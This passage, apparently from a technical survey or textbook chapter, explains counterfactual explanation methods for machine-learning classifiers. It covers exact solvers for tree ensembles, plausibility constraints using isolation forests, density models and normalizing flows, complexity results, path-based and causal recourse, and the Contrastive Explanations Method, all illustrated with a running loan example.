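| Number of features changed | 13.2% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Sum of changes (L1) | 20.4% | 100.3% | 7.4% | 61.3% |
| Largest single change | 84.4% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 13.9% |

Under L1, fixing age doubled the average distance for the fifth of people whose nearest counterfactual had changed their age. Karimi and colleagues take this as a sign that the forest relies strongly on age, which may be unfair. The 84.4% in the bottom row is weaker evidence, because that measure counts only the largest change, so the solver can change age by any smaller amount without increasing the distance. Fixing age also has a drawback for auditors, because it removes age from the explanations while the forest still uses it.

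### Rules and exact outputs

These methods treat a counterfactual as plausible if it satisfies rules written by a person. MACE's standard rules keep each feature within its observed range, allow only one category per categorical feature, and fix or restrict features such as sex and age. The rules apply to each feature separately, and Karimi and colleagues leave correlations between features to future work.

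In one example from Karimi and colleagues, a model predicted that a borrower in the Credit dataset would default. The borrower's latest bill was $370 and latest payment was $40. MACE's first suggestion was a bill of $368 and a payment of $1,448. The dataset also records the largest payment in the past six months, which was $60 for this borrower, and Karimi and colleagues report no change to it. Unless it changed too, the new record is inconsistent, because the latest payment is larger than the six-month maximum.

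A single extra rule, that the latest payment cannot exceed the largest, would prevent this. Such rules are easy to add to a solver. In the loan example, requiring income and savings to stay within one unit of each other moves the nearest counterfactual from (2.33, 1) to (2.25, 1.25), at a distance of 1.5. If income is also fixed, the solver proves that no counterfactual exists. But someone has to know the relationship first, as with the rules that filtered DiCE's answers, and here the proof also depends on the limit they choose.

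The target class is the model's exact output. A fine precision ε puts the counterfactual very close to the decision boundary, and Karimi and colleagues warn that people may then be told that a few dollars would change the decision. They attribute this to the classifier and suggest that such an answer is more useful to its designers than to applicants. Ustun and colleagues point out that someone who makes the recommended changes may still be refused if another feature has shifted in the meantime. For example, an applicant who reaches (2.33, 1) would be refused after any fall in savings.

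Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use solvers to guarantee the new prediction over a region of inputs. Their explanations give some features new values, hold others at their old values, and let the rest vary. For example, an income of 2.67 secures the loan for any non-negative savings, but requires a slightly larger raise. In tests on tree ensembles and ReLU networks, these explanations generally changed no more features than those from popular methods that return a single point.

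## Provably nearest counterfactuals for tree ensembles

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, often a hundred or more. The main kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees, both still among the most accurate models for tabular data. Gradient search does not work on ensembles, just as it does not work on single trees, while MACE works but is slow. Later exact methods are much faster because they use the way trees divide the input space.

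### A finite search

Each split in a tree usually compares one feature with a fixed threshold. Two applicants who fall on the same side of every threshold in the ensemble take the same path through every tree, so they get the same prediction. The thresholds therefore cut the input space into boxes, or *cells*, each with a constant prediction. There are finitely many cells, and the closest point in each is easy to find. A feature already within the cell's range stays as it is, and every other feature moves to the nearest edge. The nearest counterfactual is the closest of these points among the cells of the target class.

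Suppose the bank replaces its linear formula with a forest of three trees, each with a single split. The first tree votes for approval if income is above 2, the second if savings are above 1.5, and the third if income is above 3. Approval requires two votes. These splits divide income into three intervals and savings into two, which makes six cells. The table gives the distance from the applicant at (1, 1) to each cell.

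| Income | Savings | Votes | Decision | L1 distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | up to 1.5 | 0 | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| up to 2 | above 1.5 | 1 | refuse | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | up to 1.5 | 1 | refuse | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | above 1.5 | 2 | approve | 1.5 | 2 |
| above 3 | up to 1.5 | 2 | approve | 2 | 1 |
| above 3 | above 1.5 | 3 | approve | 2.5 | 2 |

Under L1 distance, the nearest approved cell is 1.5 away, and the applicant needs an income just above 2 and savings just above 1.5. If distance is the number of changed features, the best counterfactual has an income above 3 and unchanged savings. Someone at exactly (2, 1.5) would get no votes, so a program has to step slightly past each threshold. Valid counterfactuals can therefore approach an L1 distance of 1.5 but not reach it.

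Checking every cell works only for small ensembles. A forest with ten numerical features and 50 thresholds on each has 51¹⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁷. A single tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, so a program can check them all. In a forest, each cell corresponds to a combination of leaves, one from each tree, and many combinations are impossible because their leaves set contradictory conditions. An exact method has to find the best consistent combination without checking them all.

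### Three encodings

The loan forest is small enough to write out as an integer program. Let a, b and c be 1 if the trees that test for an income above 2, savings above 1.5 and an income above 3 vote for approval, and 0 otherwise. The nearest counterfactual under L1 solves

minimise a + 0.5b + c
subject to: a + b + c ≥ 2, and c ≤ a

Raising income above 2 adds 1 to the distance, and raising it above 3 adds another 1. The constraint c ≤ a keeps the votes consistent, because an income above 3 is also above 2. Without it, b = c = 1 and a = 0 would also give a distance of 1.5, but would describe an income that is both above 3 and at most 2. The constraint leaves a = b = 1 and c = 0 as the only optimal solution.

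Real forests have thousands of splits, and the size of the integer program depends on how it represents them. Earlier programs used a binary variable for every leaf of every tree and more for the thresholds. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) introduced OCEAN, which instead uses one binary variable for each level of each tree to record whether the counterfactual goes left or right at that depth. One is enough because an input visits only one node per level. For 100 trees of depth 5, OCEAN needs 500 binary variables for the levels, compared with up to 3,200 for the leaves alone in earlier programs. Additional continuous variables trace the path through each tree and link it to the feature values.

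In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forests with MaxSAT*, Raevskaya and Lehtonen (2025) instead reduce the problem to true-or-false statements. A MaxSAT solver receives hard clauses, which must hold, and soft clauses, which it may break for a penalty. For the loan forest, the hard clauses require two votes and rule out contradictory incomes. The soft clauses are "income is at most 2" (weight 1), "savings are at most 1.5" (weight 0.5) and "income is at most 3" (weight 1). The refused applicant satisfies all three. The solver looks for the set of soft clauses to break with the lowest total weight, and the weights make that total equal to the L1 distance.

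*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) presents CPCF, which uses constraint programming. Each variable starts with a list of possible values, and the solver keeps deleting values that cannot be part of any solution. CPCF gives each numerical feature one whole-number variable, the index of its interval. In the loan forest, income can be 0, 1 or 2 and savings can be 0 or 1. If income is 0, only one tree can still vote for approval, so the solver deletes that value. If it then tries an income of 1, savings must be 1. A lookup table gives each interval's contribution to the distance, so changing the distance measure only changes the table. In OCEAN, switching to squared distances turns a linear program into a quadratic one.

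The loan forest uses *hard voting*, which counts the trees' votes. *Soft voting* averages their probabilities instead, and can lead to a different decision. If three trees give approval probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, two of them favour approval but the average is only 0.43. An optimality certificate holds only for the voting rule that the solver encoded. The *Weighted MaxSAT Backend* documentation for the Python library ocean-py describes a hard-voting option, which is appropriate only for forests that decide that way.

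### Which solver is fastest

Khouna, Emine and colleagues compared these three methods and MACE on ten datasets. They used hard-voting random forests, soft-voting random forests and XGBoost, a kind of gradient-boosted ensemble that MACE does not support. The standard ensemble had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5. For each dataset and type of ensemble, they explained 50 predictions in each of five repetitions, or 2,500 predictions per type, and stopped any search after 900 seconds. Because all exact methods reach the same minimum distance, they compared the time each method took to build and solve its program or formula.

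For hard-voting forests, MaxSAT solved the most cases and was generally fastest, because the requirement that most trees vote for the target class is already close to a logical formula. Soft voting requires adding up decimal scores, which takes a very large number of true-or-false clauses to encode. On soft-voting forests, CPCF was fastest and proved optimality in almost every case. Its median time ranged from 1.4 seconds on student performance data to 11.6 seconds on spam email data, compared with 5.8 and 61.9 seconds for OCEAN.

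Building the program accounts for most of this difference. When Khouna, Emine and colleagues counted only solving time, OCEAN and CPCF were about equally fast. A bank that built the program once and reused it for every applicant would therefore gain much less from switching to CPCF. Building time also helps explain why Parmentier and Vidal reported averages of only 0.5 to 3.0 seconds for OCEAN on eight of the same datasets.

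CPCF's lead over OCEAN on soft-voting forests and XGBoost grew with more or deeper trees. MaxSAT remained the fastest on most sizes of hard-voting forest, although its time rose more steeply than CPCF's with more trees. A master's thesis from Aalto University with the same title as Raevskaya and Lehtonen's paper found that MaxSAT did best on mostly categorical data, which needs no thresholds. MACE was the fastest method in one of the 3,380 comparisons that Khouna, Emine and colleagues made.

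If stopped early, OCEAN and CPCF can also return the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the minimum distance. If that counterfactual is at distance 2 and the bound is 1.8, the nearest one is at most 0.2 closer. CPCF usually found good counterfactuals sooner than OCEAN.

### How far heuristics overshoot

Exact search is worthwhile only if faster, approximate methods give noticeably worse answers. One such method, Feature Tweaking, tries alternative paths through one tree at a time and checks whether the change flips the forest's prediction. In the loan example, raising income enough to win the vote of the tree with a threshold of 3 also wins the vote of the tree with a threshold of 2, so the method would suggest raising income by 2, a third more than the minimum of 1.5. If the tree with the threshold of 3 tested age instead, no change aimed at a single tree would win two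 votes, and the method would find no counterfactual.

Parmentier and Vidal measured this on 20 refused cases from each of eight datasets. On six datasets, Feature Tweaking's counterfactuals were 1.4 to 31.7 times as far away as the nearest ones, and on the other two it found no valid counterfactual. It was no faster than OCEAN on most datasets.

*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) reports a larger test, with 1,000 queries on each of five datasets and forests of 100 trees. Feature Tweaking failed on 41% to 93% of the queries. A version of DiCE that samples candidates instead of following gradients failed on 1% to 17%, and on one dataset its valid answers were 4.8 times as far away as necessary. Two heuristics designed for forests, LIRE and EECE, always found a valid counterfactual, but on their worst dataset these were 3.4 and 2.3 times as far away as necessary. The errors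 varied a lot between datasets, and on data about reoffending, every method that found an answer came within about 10% of the optimum on average.

Some of this extra distance serves other goals. LIRE considers only regions that contain training data, which makes its answers more realistic, and DiCE searches for a varied set of answers as well as close ones. Feature Tweaking has no comparable goal to justify its extra distance. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal also warn that errors may be uneven, so that one applicant gets nearly the smallest possible change and another gets a much larger one than necessary. Their averages do not show how often this happens or whether it affects some groups more than others.

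The CF-Maps method makes exact answers nearly as fast as heuristic ones. It converts the forest once into a list of boxes, each with a constant prediction, merging many neighbouring cells. It stores the boxes for each class in a search tree that groups nearby boxes. For a new applicant, it computes the least possible distance to each group and skips any group that cannot contain a box closer than the best one so far, so the answer is still provably the nearest.

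After this preparation, CF-Maps took between 1.4 and 45 milliseconds per query, compared with 0.6 to 43 seconds for OCEAN. The preparation took from 0.2 seconds to more than nine minutes. Based on these times, CF-Maps takes less total time than OCEAN after about 500 queries on breast cancer data, where preparation took longest, and after 11 queries on another medical dataset, where OCEAN was especially slow.

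A second version stops the preparation after a million boxes and leaves the rest of the space unexplored. If the nearest known box of the target class is no further away than the nearest unexplored region, the answer is still optimal. Otherwise, the error is at most the difference between the two distances. With 1,000 trees of depth 10 on the breast cancer data, stopping early cut preparation from 6,633 seconds to 180, and the method still certified every answer as optimal.

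### Isolation forests as a plausibility constraint

As with other classifiers, the nearest counterfactual for a forest can lie far from any real data. To prevent this, Parmentier and Vidal added an *isolation forest*, a separate set of trees that detects outliers.

An isolation forest splits random samples of the data at random thresholds until most records are alone in their leaves. Unusual records end up alone after a few splits, while typical ones take many. If past loan applicants lie close to the line where income equals savings, a split at an income of 3.5 and another at savings of 2 are enough to separate (5, 1) from nearly everyone. The same two splits leave (5, 5) among many similar applicants. The constraint on the counterfactual is

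(1/T) Σ Lₜ(x′) ≥ H

where T is the number of isolation trees, Lₜ(x′) is the length of the path that x′ takes through tree t, and H is the shortest average path allowed. When a tree stops before separating all the records in a leaf, Lₜ includes an estimate of how many more splits they would have needed.

OCEAN and CPCF train the isolation forest only on examples of the target class and set H so that about 10% of those examples count as outliers. Since the isolation forest consists of trees, the solver can encode it the same way as the classifier. The isolation forest's thresholds cut the space into smaller cells, but there are still finitely many, so the search remains exact. Unlike a density threshold, this constraint does not require an estimate of the data density.

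Khouna, Emine and colleagues tested the constraint on soft-voting forests, with an isolation forest of 100 trees. The table gives their results for six of the ten datasets, with median times in seconds.

| Dataset | Nearest counterfactuals that pass the test | CPCF, without constraint | CPCF, with constraint | OCEAN, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 18% | 1.6 | 18.5 | 78.5 |
| Breast cancer | 22% | 1.9 | 16.5 | 38.0 |
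| Spam emails | 50% | 11.6 | 43.4 | 106.7 |
| German credit | 68% | 3.4 | 12.2 | 50.7 |
| COMPAS | 82% | 2.0 | 17.8 | 48.4 |
| Adult | 96% | 4.6 | 10.9 | 27.0 |

The percentages are for CPCF without the constraint. With the constraint, every counterfactual passed on all ten datasets. The same isolation forest defines the constraint and checks the result, so passing is guaranteed and is not independent evidence that the counterfactuals are realistic.

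Plausible counterfactuals can also be much further away. Parmentier and Vidal found that requiring plausibility raised the average distance from 0.21 to 0.40 on Adult, and from 0.03 to 0.56 on data about credit-card defaults. The distance stayed the same on spam emails and online news, where all the nearest counterfactuals already met the constraint. They argue that the increase should not be counted as a drawback of plausibility, because a nearby but misleading target may not help anyone.

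The two studies disagree about how often the nearest counterfactual is plausible. For credit-card defaults, none passed the plausibility test in 2021, but 70% did in 2026. For spam emails, the share fell from 100% to 50%. Khouna, Emine and colleagues used a more refined path length, looked for changes towards either class instead of just one, and dropped the restrictions on age and sex. The earlier figures also come from small samples. Still, such large differences suggest that we can learn little about a dataset from a pass rate unless we know the exact test and search problem.

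### How hard the problem is

These solvers are fast on many forests, but no known method is fast on all of them. In complexity theory, an algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve, and NP contains those for which such an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes". A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

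Artelt and colleagues collected results on one such problem, whether a valid counterfactual exists within a given distance. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for linear classifiers, single decision trees and monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and for ensembles of linear classifiers, and NP-hard for tree ensembles. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with continuous features, it is NP-complete under L1 distance but solvable in polynomial time under Euclidean distance.

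The linear case shows how a plausibility constraint can make an easy problem hard. Suppose all features are yes-or-no and distance is the number of features changed. An algorithm can rank the possible changes by how much each adds to the score, then apply the largest ones until the applicant passes the threshold. Freezing a feature just removes it from the list. But if the resulting record must also pass a learned plausibility test, the changes that each add most to the score may together produce a record that fails it. The problem becomes NP-complete when the test is a ReLU network, though simpler tests can make it easier. A ReLU network can represent any logical formula, so even finding one record that it accepts can be as hard as satisfying the formula.

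Accepting an approximate answer does not always make the problem tractable. Wachter's objective adds the squared prediction error to λ times the cost of the change. Artelt and colleagues proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of its minimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. The result holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models, all with binary features.

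The factor can be this large because λ can be tiny. If some input reaches the target score exactly, the objective can be as low as 0.001 or far less, while an algorithm that misses the score by 1 gets a value of at least 1. The result is therefore mainly about how hard it is to reach the target at all. It does not mean that valid counterfactuals found in practice are likely to be extremely far from the nearest one.

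These hardness results describe worst cases, so an algorithm that is slow on some specially built forests can still be fast on those that banks train. In the comparison by Khouna, Emine and colleagues, OCEAN and CPCF each proved optimality within 15 minutes for more than 99% of queries on standard ensembles. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have made integer-programming solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

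Most of the proofs also assume discrete features, usually binary ones. This matters little for tree ensembles, because a split at 0.5 makes a continuous feature binary and the hard cases carry over to continuous features. Much less is known about other nonlinear models with continuous features, including how close gradient search comes to the optimum.

The results also depend on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, and even if it holds, NP-hard problems do not necessarily take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the logic problem from which Artelt and colleagues derive their new theorems. It implied that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables n. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Lance Fortnow reported on the blog *Computational Complexity*. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm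 for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) also refuted it, with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^cn for every positive constant c.

The refutation does not affect the hardness results above, which assume only that P ≠ NP. It also does not make counterfactual search faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

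## Requiring a minimum data density

Instead of using an isolation forest, a method can estimate how densely the data fill each part of the input space and reject counterfactuals from sparse regions. The search problem becomes

minimise d(x, x′) over x′
subject to: f(x′) = target class, and p(x′ | target class) ≥ δ

Here p(x′ | target class) is the estimated density at x′ among members of the target class, and δ is the lowest density that counts as realistic.

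In the loan example, past applicants lie close to the line x1 = x2, so the condition |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.4 can replace a density threshold. The nearest answer under Euclidean distance, (2.2, 1.4), violates this condition because income exceeds savings by 0.8. The nearest approved point inside the band is (2.1, 1.7), which increases the distance only from 1.26 to 1.30. Under L1 distance, the answer moves from (2.33, 1) to the same point, but the distance increases more, from 1.33 to 1.8. Real data rarely fill such a simple band, so each method needs a density estimate that a search algorithm can handle.

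### Gaussian mixtures and convex regions

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, estimate the density with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of m bell-shaped clusters:

p(x) = Σ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Σⱼ)

Cluster j has weight πⱼ, centre μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ, which describes how far it spreads in each direction. The points where this sum is at least δ can form a bent region or several separate ones, and a search can get stuck in the wrong part. Artelt and Hammer therefore replace the sum with its largest term. A point then passes if a single cluster gives it enough density, which for cluster j means

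(x′ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (x′ − μⱼ) ≤ rⱼ

where rⱼ depends on δ and on the cluster's weight and spread. In two dimensions the points that satisfy this inequality fill an ellipse. An ellipse is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The approved side of a linear classifier is convex too, so finding the nearest point in the overlap is a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also the global one. The algorithm solves one such problem per cluster and returns the closest answer.

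The largest term never exceeds the full sum, so every point that passes this test also meets the threshold under the original mixture. However, the test can also reject points that meet the threshold. If δ is 0.1 and two overlapping clusters each contribute a density of 0.06 at a point, the mixture's density there is 0.12, but the test rejects the point because neither term reaches 0.1. The method may then return a more distant counterfactual than necessary.

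Artelt and Hammer tested the constraint on five small datasets, with a linear classifier and a decision tree. They measured the results with a different estimator, a kernel density estimate, which sums small bumps placed on every training example. For the linear classifier on iris data, the median log-density rose from −34.6 to −0.8, while the median L1 distance rose from 1.8 to 4.1. On wine data, the distance rose almost tenfold, from 5.2 to 49.6. On house prices, it nearly doubled, for a small gain in log-density from −39.5 to −38.1. The constraint adds little computing time, with one search taking about 70 milliseconds instead of 30, but the counterfactuals can require far larger changes.

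### How a normalizing flow computes a density

A few bell-shaped clusters describe many datasets badly. A *normalizing flow* is a neural network that learns an invertible function between the data and a simple distribution, usually a standard normal one. Suppose z is standard normal and x = 3 + 0.5z. The values of x are packed twice as tightly as those of z, so the density at x is twice the density at the matching z. With more features the rule is

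p(x) = p(z) |det(∂z/∂x)|

where z is the point that the flow assigns to x. The determinant measures how much the flow stretches or shrinks volumes around x. This likelihood is exact in the sense that the formula gives the flow's own density without approximation. The flow itself can still be wrong about the data.

The determinant is expensive to compute for an arbitrary network. A *masked autoregressive flow* avoids this by processing the features in a fixed order. Each layer computes

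zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where the network calculates the shift mᵢ and the scale sᵢ from the earlier features x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ only. Masks remove the connections that would let later features influence them. The determinant is then simply 1/(s₁s₂…s_d). Several layers in a row can represent complicated shapes, and training adjusts them to maximise the log-density of the training examples. If the network also receives the class as an input, it estimates a separate density for each class.

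One layer is enough to model the loan applicants. Suppose approved applicants have an average income of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and their savings equal their income on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The flow sends (2.2, 1.4) to (−0.8, −4), and the formula gives this application a density of about 0.0002. It sends (2.1, 1.7) to (−0.9, −2), and the density is about 0.07. The two applications are similar, but their densities differ by a factor of about 370.

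### PPCEF

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, introduced PPCEF, which follows the gradients of both the classifier and a masked autoregressive flow. With f(x′) as the predicted probability of the target class, it minimises

d(x, x′) + λ[max(0.5 + ε − f(x′), 0) + max(δ − p(x′ | target class), 0)]

The search starts at the factual and changes only x′. The first term in the brackets is zero once the classifier favours the target class by a small margin ε, and the second is zero once the density reaches δ. Once both are zero, only the distance matters. With more than two classes, the target's probability must exceed that of every other class by ε. When Wielopolski and colleagues replaced the first term with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as confidence rises, the average L1 distance on law-school data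 rose from 0.37 to 0.97.

PPCEF enforces both conditions through penalties, so it guarantees neither. On the same data, 48% of the counterfactuals were valid with λ = 1 and 99% with λ = 2. Wielopolski and colleagues used λ = 100 in their main tests on seven datasets with only numerical features. They compared PPCEF with five other methods, including Wachter's search and the convex method. The table gives results for logistic regression on four of the datasets. Each cell shows the share of counterfactuals that met the density threshold and their average Euclidean distance from the factual.

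| Dataset | Features | Artelt and Hammer | Wachter | PPCEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 3 | 40%, 0.20 | 39%, 0.35 | 100%, 0.23 |
| Wine | 13 | 1%, 0.65 | 1%, 0.78 | 100%, 0.53 |
| FICO home loans | 23 | no answers | 0%, 0.37 | 100%, 0.23 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 4%, 2.43 | 8%, 1.20 | 100%, 1.33 |

The percentages are biased towards PPCEF because the same flow is used to guide its search and to test which counterfactuals pass. The convex method satisfies a threshold under a Gaussian mixture, so its low scores partly reflect differences between the two density models. An isolation forest gives PPCEF more independent support, rating its average counterfactual as normal on all seven datasets.

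Wachter's search produced counterfactuals further from the original inputs than PPCEF's on three of these four datasets, probably because of its settings. It has fewer conditions to meet, so at its optimum its counterfactuals should be no further away. A method that pulls the search towards prototypes is a better baseline for measuring how much distance plausibility adds. PPCEF's counterfactuals were 1.3 to 2.3 times as far away as that method's, at most 49% of which met the density threshold on these datasets.

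PPCEF also works with neural networks, which the convex method does not support. With a three-layer network on the home-loan data, all its counterfactuals met the density threshold but only 92% were valid. The other 8% resembled approved applicants under the flow's density estimate, but the network still classified them as refusals. PPCEF took 25 seconds for the whole test set, compared with 6.5 hours for Wachter's search. Much of this gap comes from PPCEF processing all the cases together instead of one at a time.

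*CeFlow* (2023) uses a flow differently. It converts the factual into its code z and produces the counterfactual by running the flow in reverse.

### FACE and paths through the data

A counterfactual in a dense region may still be hard to reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who learn that they should double their salary, which may be difficult unless they first improve their skills. FACE therefore also requires a path through dense data from the factual to the counterfactual. It measures the length of a path γ as

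∫ −log p(γ(t)) |γ′(t)| dt

so that a stretch through sparse data counts as longer than an equal stretch through dense data. The algorithm approximates this with past records:

1. Treat each training record as a point and connect any two that are at most ε apart, leaving out connections that break a rule, such as a fall in age.
2. Give each connection a length equal to its ordinary length times −log p at its midpoint.
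3. Mark as candidates all records that the classifier assigns to the target class with enough confidence and whose density is high enough.
4. Use Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the candidate with the shortest path from the factual.

Suppose the bank's records include applicants at (1.5, 1.4), (1.9, 2.1), (2.2, 2.1) and (2.4, 1), and the bank approved the last two. The applicant at (2.4, 1) is closer to ours, 1.40 away compared with 1.63. But if ε is 0.9, no other applicant is near enough to connect to (2.4, 1), so FACE returns (2.2, 2.1) and a path through the first two records. This answer is further from our applicant than (2.1, 1.7), which matches no past applicant.

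The result depends heavily on ε. On an artificial dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues found no counterfactual with strict settings, a good one with looser settings and a bad one with even looser ones. Checking density only at the midpoint can also miss a gap elsewhere on a long connection. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) offers a stricter version, which requires every point on a step to exceed the density threshold, and a looser one, which applies the threshold to the average density.

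Returning real records guarantees that somebody has had that combination of features, but it may expose private data. Storing the connections also takes about 80 gigabytes of memory for 100,000 records. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza, 2025) avoids both problems by planning the path over a learned density. Its method, DAACE, looks for a path made of a few straight lines, and two were usually enough. On 15 synthetic datasets, DAACE's paths were generally shorter than FACE's, even when FACE had access to the true density and DAACE had to estimate it with a flow.

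Those lengths do not measure whether a person could follow the path. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE only on artificial data and on images of digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a series of other zeros. They left it to future work to find out how well such paths match real changes.

### The causal objection

Each record in a FACE path usually describes a different person, so the path does not show that anyone moved along it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use an example to show why advice about actions needs a causal model. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the bank approves if

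salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000.

The nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. But if people save 30% of any rise in salary, earning $10,000 more also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the two changes together are just enough to change the prediction. Karimi and colleagues use a cost measure that divides each deliberate change by the feature's range. It gives the salary rise about half the cost of adding $5,000 to the balance.

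Density cannot replace this causal knowledge. Suppose that in the loan example each extra unit of income leads to an extra unit of savings. Raising income by 1 then moves the applicant from (1, 1) to (2, 2), and the bank approves the loan. If instead family wealth determines both features and neither affects the other, the same raise moves the applicant to (2, 1), which scores 7, and the bank refuses. Both situations can produce identical records of past applicants, and therefore the same density estimate and the same counterfactual.

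Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice for 50 refused applicants in the German credit data. Actions taken directly from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the best causal actions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These results depend on a causal graph that the researchers assumed and linear equations they fitted to the data. The researchers did not test counterfactuals with a density constraint.

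The usual reply is that the true causal model is seldom known. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that without the true equations, no amount of data can generally guarantee that advice will succeed, unless the changed features affect no others. In a simulated loan dataset where they knew these equations, advice based on fitted linear equations led a logistic regression model to approve only 19% of applicants. A method that averaged over many possible equations led to approval for all of them, but required slightly larger changes. This method still needs the correct causal graph and assumes that no hidden factor, such as family wealth, influences several features.

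A bank without a trustworthy causal graph can still use a density constraint to describe a realistic approved applicant, but it has much less reason to present the differences between that applicant and a rejected one as a plan for the rejected applicant to follow.

### Choosing δ and estimating density in many dimensions

Density values depend on the units of the features. Recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds divides every density by 1,000, so δ has to be set from the data. The convex method and PPCEF both set δ to the median density of the training examples. This classes about half of the real examples as implausible, whereas the isolation forests in OCEAN and CPCF exclude only about 10%. Valero-Leal and colleagues start from the average log-density and subtract between zero and one standard deviation. None of these choices is based on evidence about what people consider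 realistic.

Density estimates also become less reliable as the number of features grows, because the same number of records has to cover a much larger space. Artelt and Hammer reduced four of their five datasets to between 5 and 40 principal components, the main directions of variation, before estimating densities. Their test therefore ignores anything unusual in the discarded directions. In PPCEF's comparison, the convex method found no counterfactuals on the home-loan data, which has 23 features.

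Flows cope better with many features, but if two features are almost perfectly correlated, a flow can keep raising the density by squeezing its distribution ever closer to the line relating them. Valero-Leal and colleagues added a little noise to the training data to prevent the resulting numerical overflow. A density threshold chosen for one estimator can also be meaningless for another, because different estimators can give enormously different densities. On US county data with more than 100 features, Valero-Leal and colleagues' flow gave an average log-density of −98.9 and their Bayesian network one of −137.9, a density ratio of about e³⁹.

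A minimum density cannot reject an input that is unusually average, even if the density estimate is perfect. In a standard normal distribution with 64 features, the point where every feature is exactly average has a density about e³² times that of a typical example, although almost no example lies near it.

Another risk is that PPCEF's search, which follows the flow's gradients, may end up where the flow overestimates the density, much as an adversarial example exploits a classifier. On the home-loan data and a company-audit dataset, PPCEF's counterfactuals had average scores above 40 million on the local outlier factor, a separate outlier test where about 1 is normal. The test may be unreliable here, because most of the other methods had similarly extreme scores and repeated records can inflate the measure.

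### What these methods assume about data and target

All these methods treat the data manifold as the region where estimated density is high, so they count a rare but real combination of features as implausible. FACE also requires an unbroken path through that region to the counterfactual. Normalising flows need continuous inputs, so *CEL* converts categories into continuous values before fitting one.

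The convex method and PPCEF are also stricter than the classifier, because they require the counterfactual to resemble typical members of the target class. Artelt and Hammer prove that this requirement can make the classifier irrelevant to the answer. If the classifier never makes a mistake, it already assigns every point with positive density in the target class to that class, so the condition f(x′) = target class has no effect. Even an imperfect classifier has no effect on a single applicant's answer if it correctly refuses the applicant and approves the nearest sufficiently dense point.

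For example, suppose that among approved applicants, only those with income and savings both at least 3 lie in a dense enough region. The nearest such point to (1, 1) is (3, 3), which scores 12, so the bank would give the same counterfactual whether its approval threshold was 8 or 11. Artelt and Hammer saw a similar effect with images of digits. The linear classifier and the decision tree had different nearest counterfactuals, but almost identical ones under the density constraint.

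The labels used to train the density model also matter. Wielopolski and colleagues train their flow on the labels in the dataset. If these record who repaid a loan, the flow describes people who repaid, including some whom the bank's model would refuse. CEL instead trains its flow on the labels the classifier predicts. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) also train their generative model on the classifier's predictions in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, so that its explanations are faithful to the classifier.

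## An autoencoder as a penalty on unrealistic inputs

When inputs such as images have too many features for a reliable density estimate, a search can use an autoencoder's reconstruction error to measure realism instead. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), which adds this error to a gradient search as a penalty.

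CEM produces two explanations for each prediction. A *pertinent negative* is a minimal set of absent features that would change the predicted class if added to the input. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal set of features in the input that would alone produce the same prediction. Doctors reason similarly when they conclude that a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu. The three symptoms are pertinent positives, and sputum and chills are pertinent negatives, because their presence would suggest pneumonia. Adding a pertinent negative to the factual gives a counterfactual.

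### The objective

Write δ for the change, so that x′ = x + δ, and AE(x′) for the autoencoder's reconstruction of x′. To find a pertinent negative, CEM minimises

c · max(s₀(x′) − s₁(x′), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²

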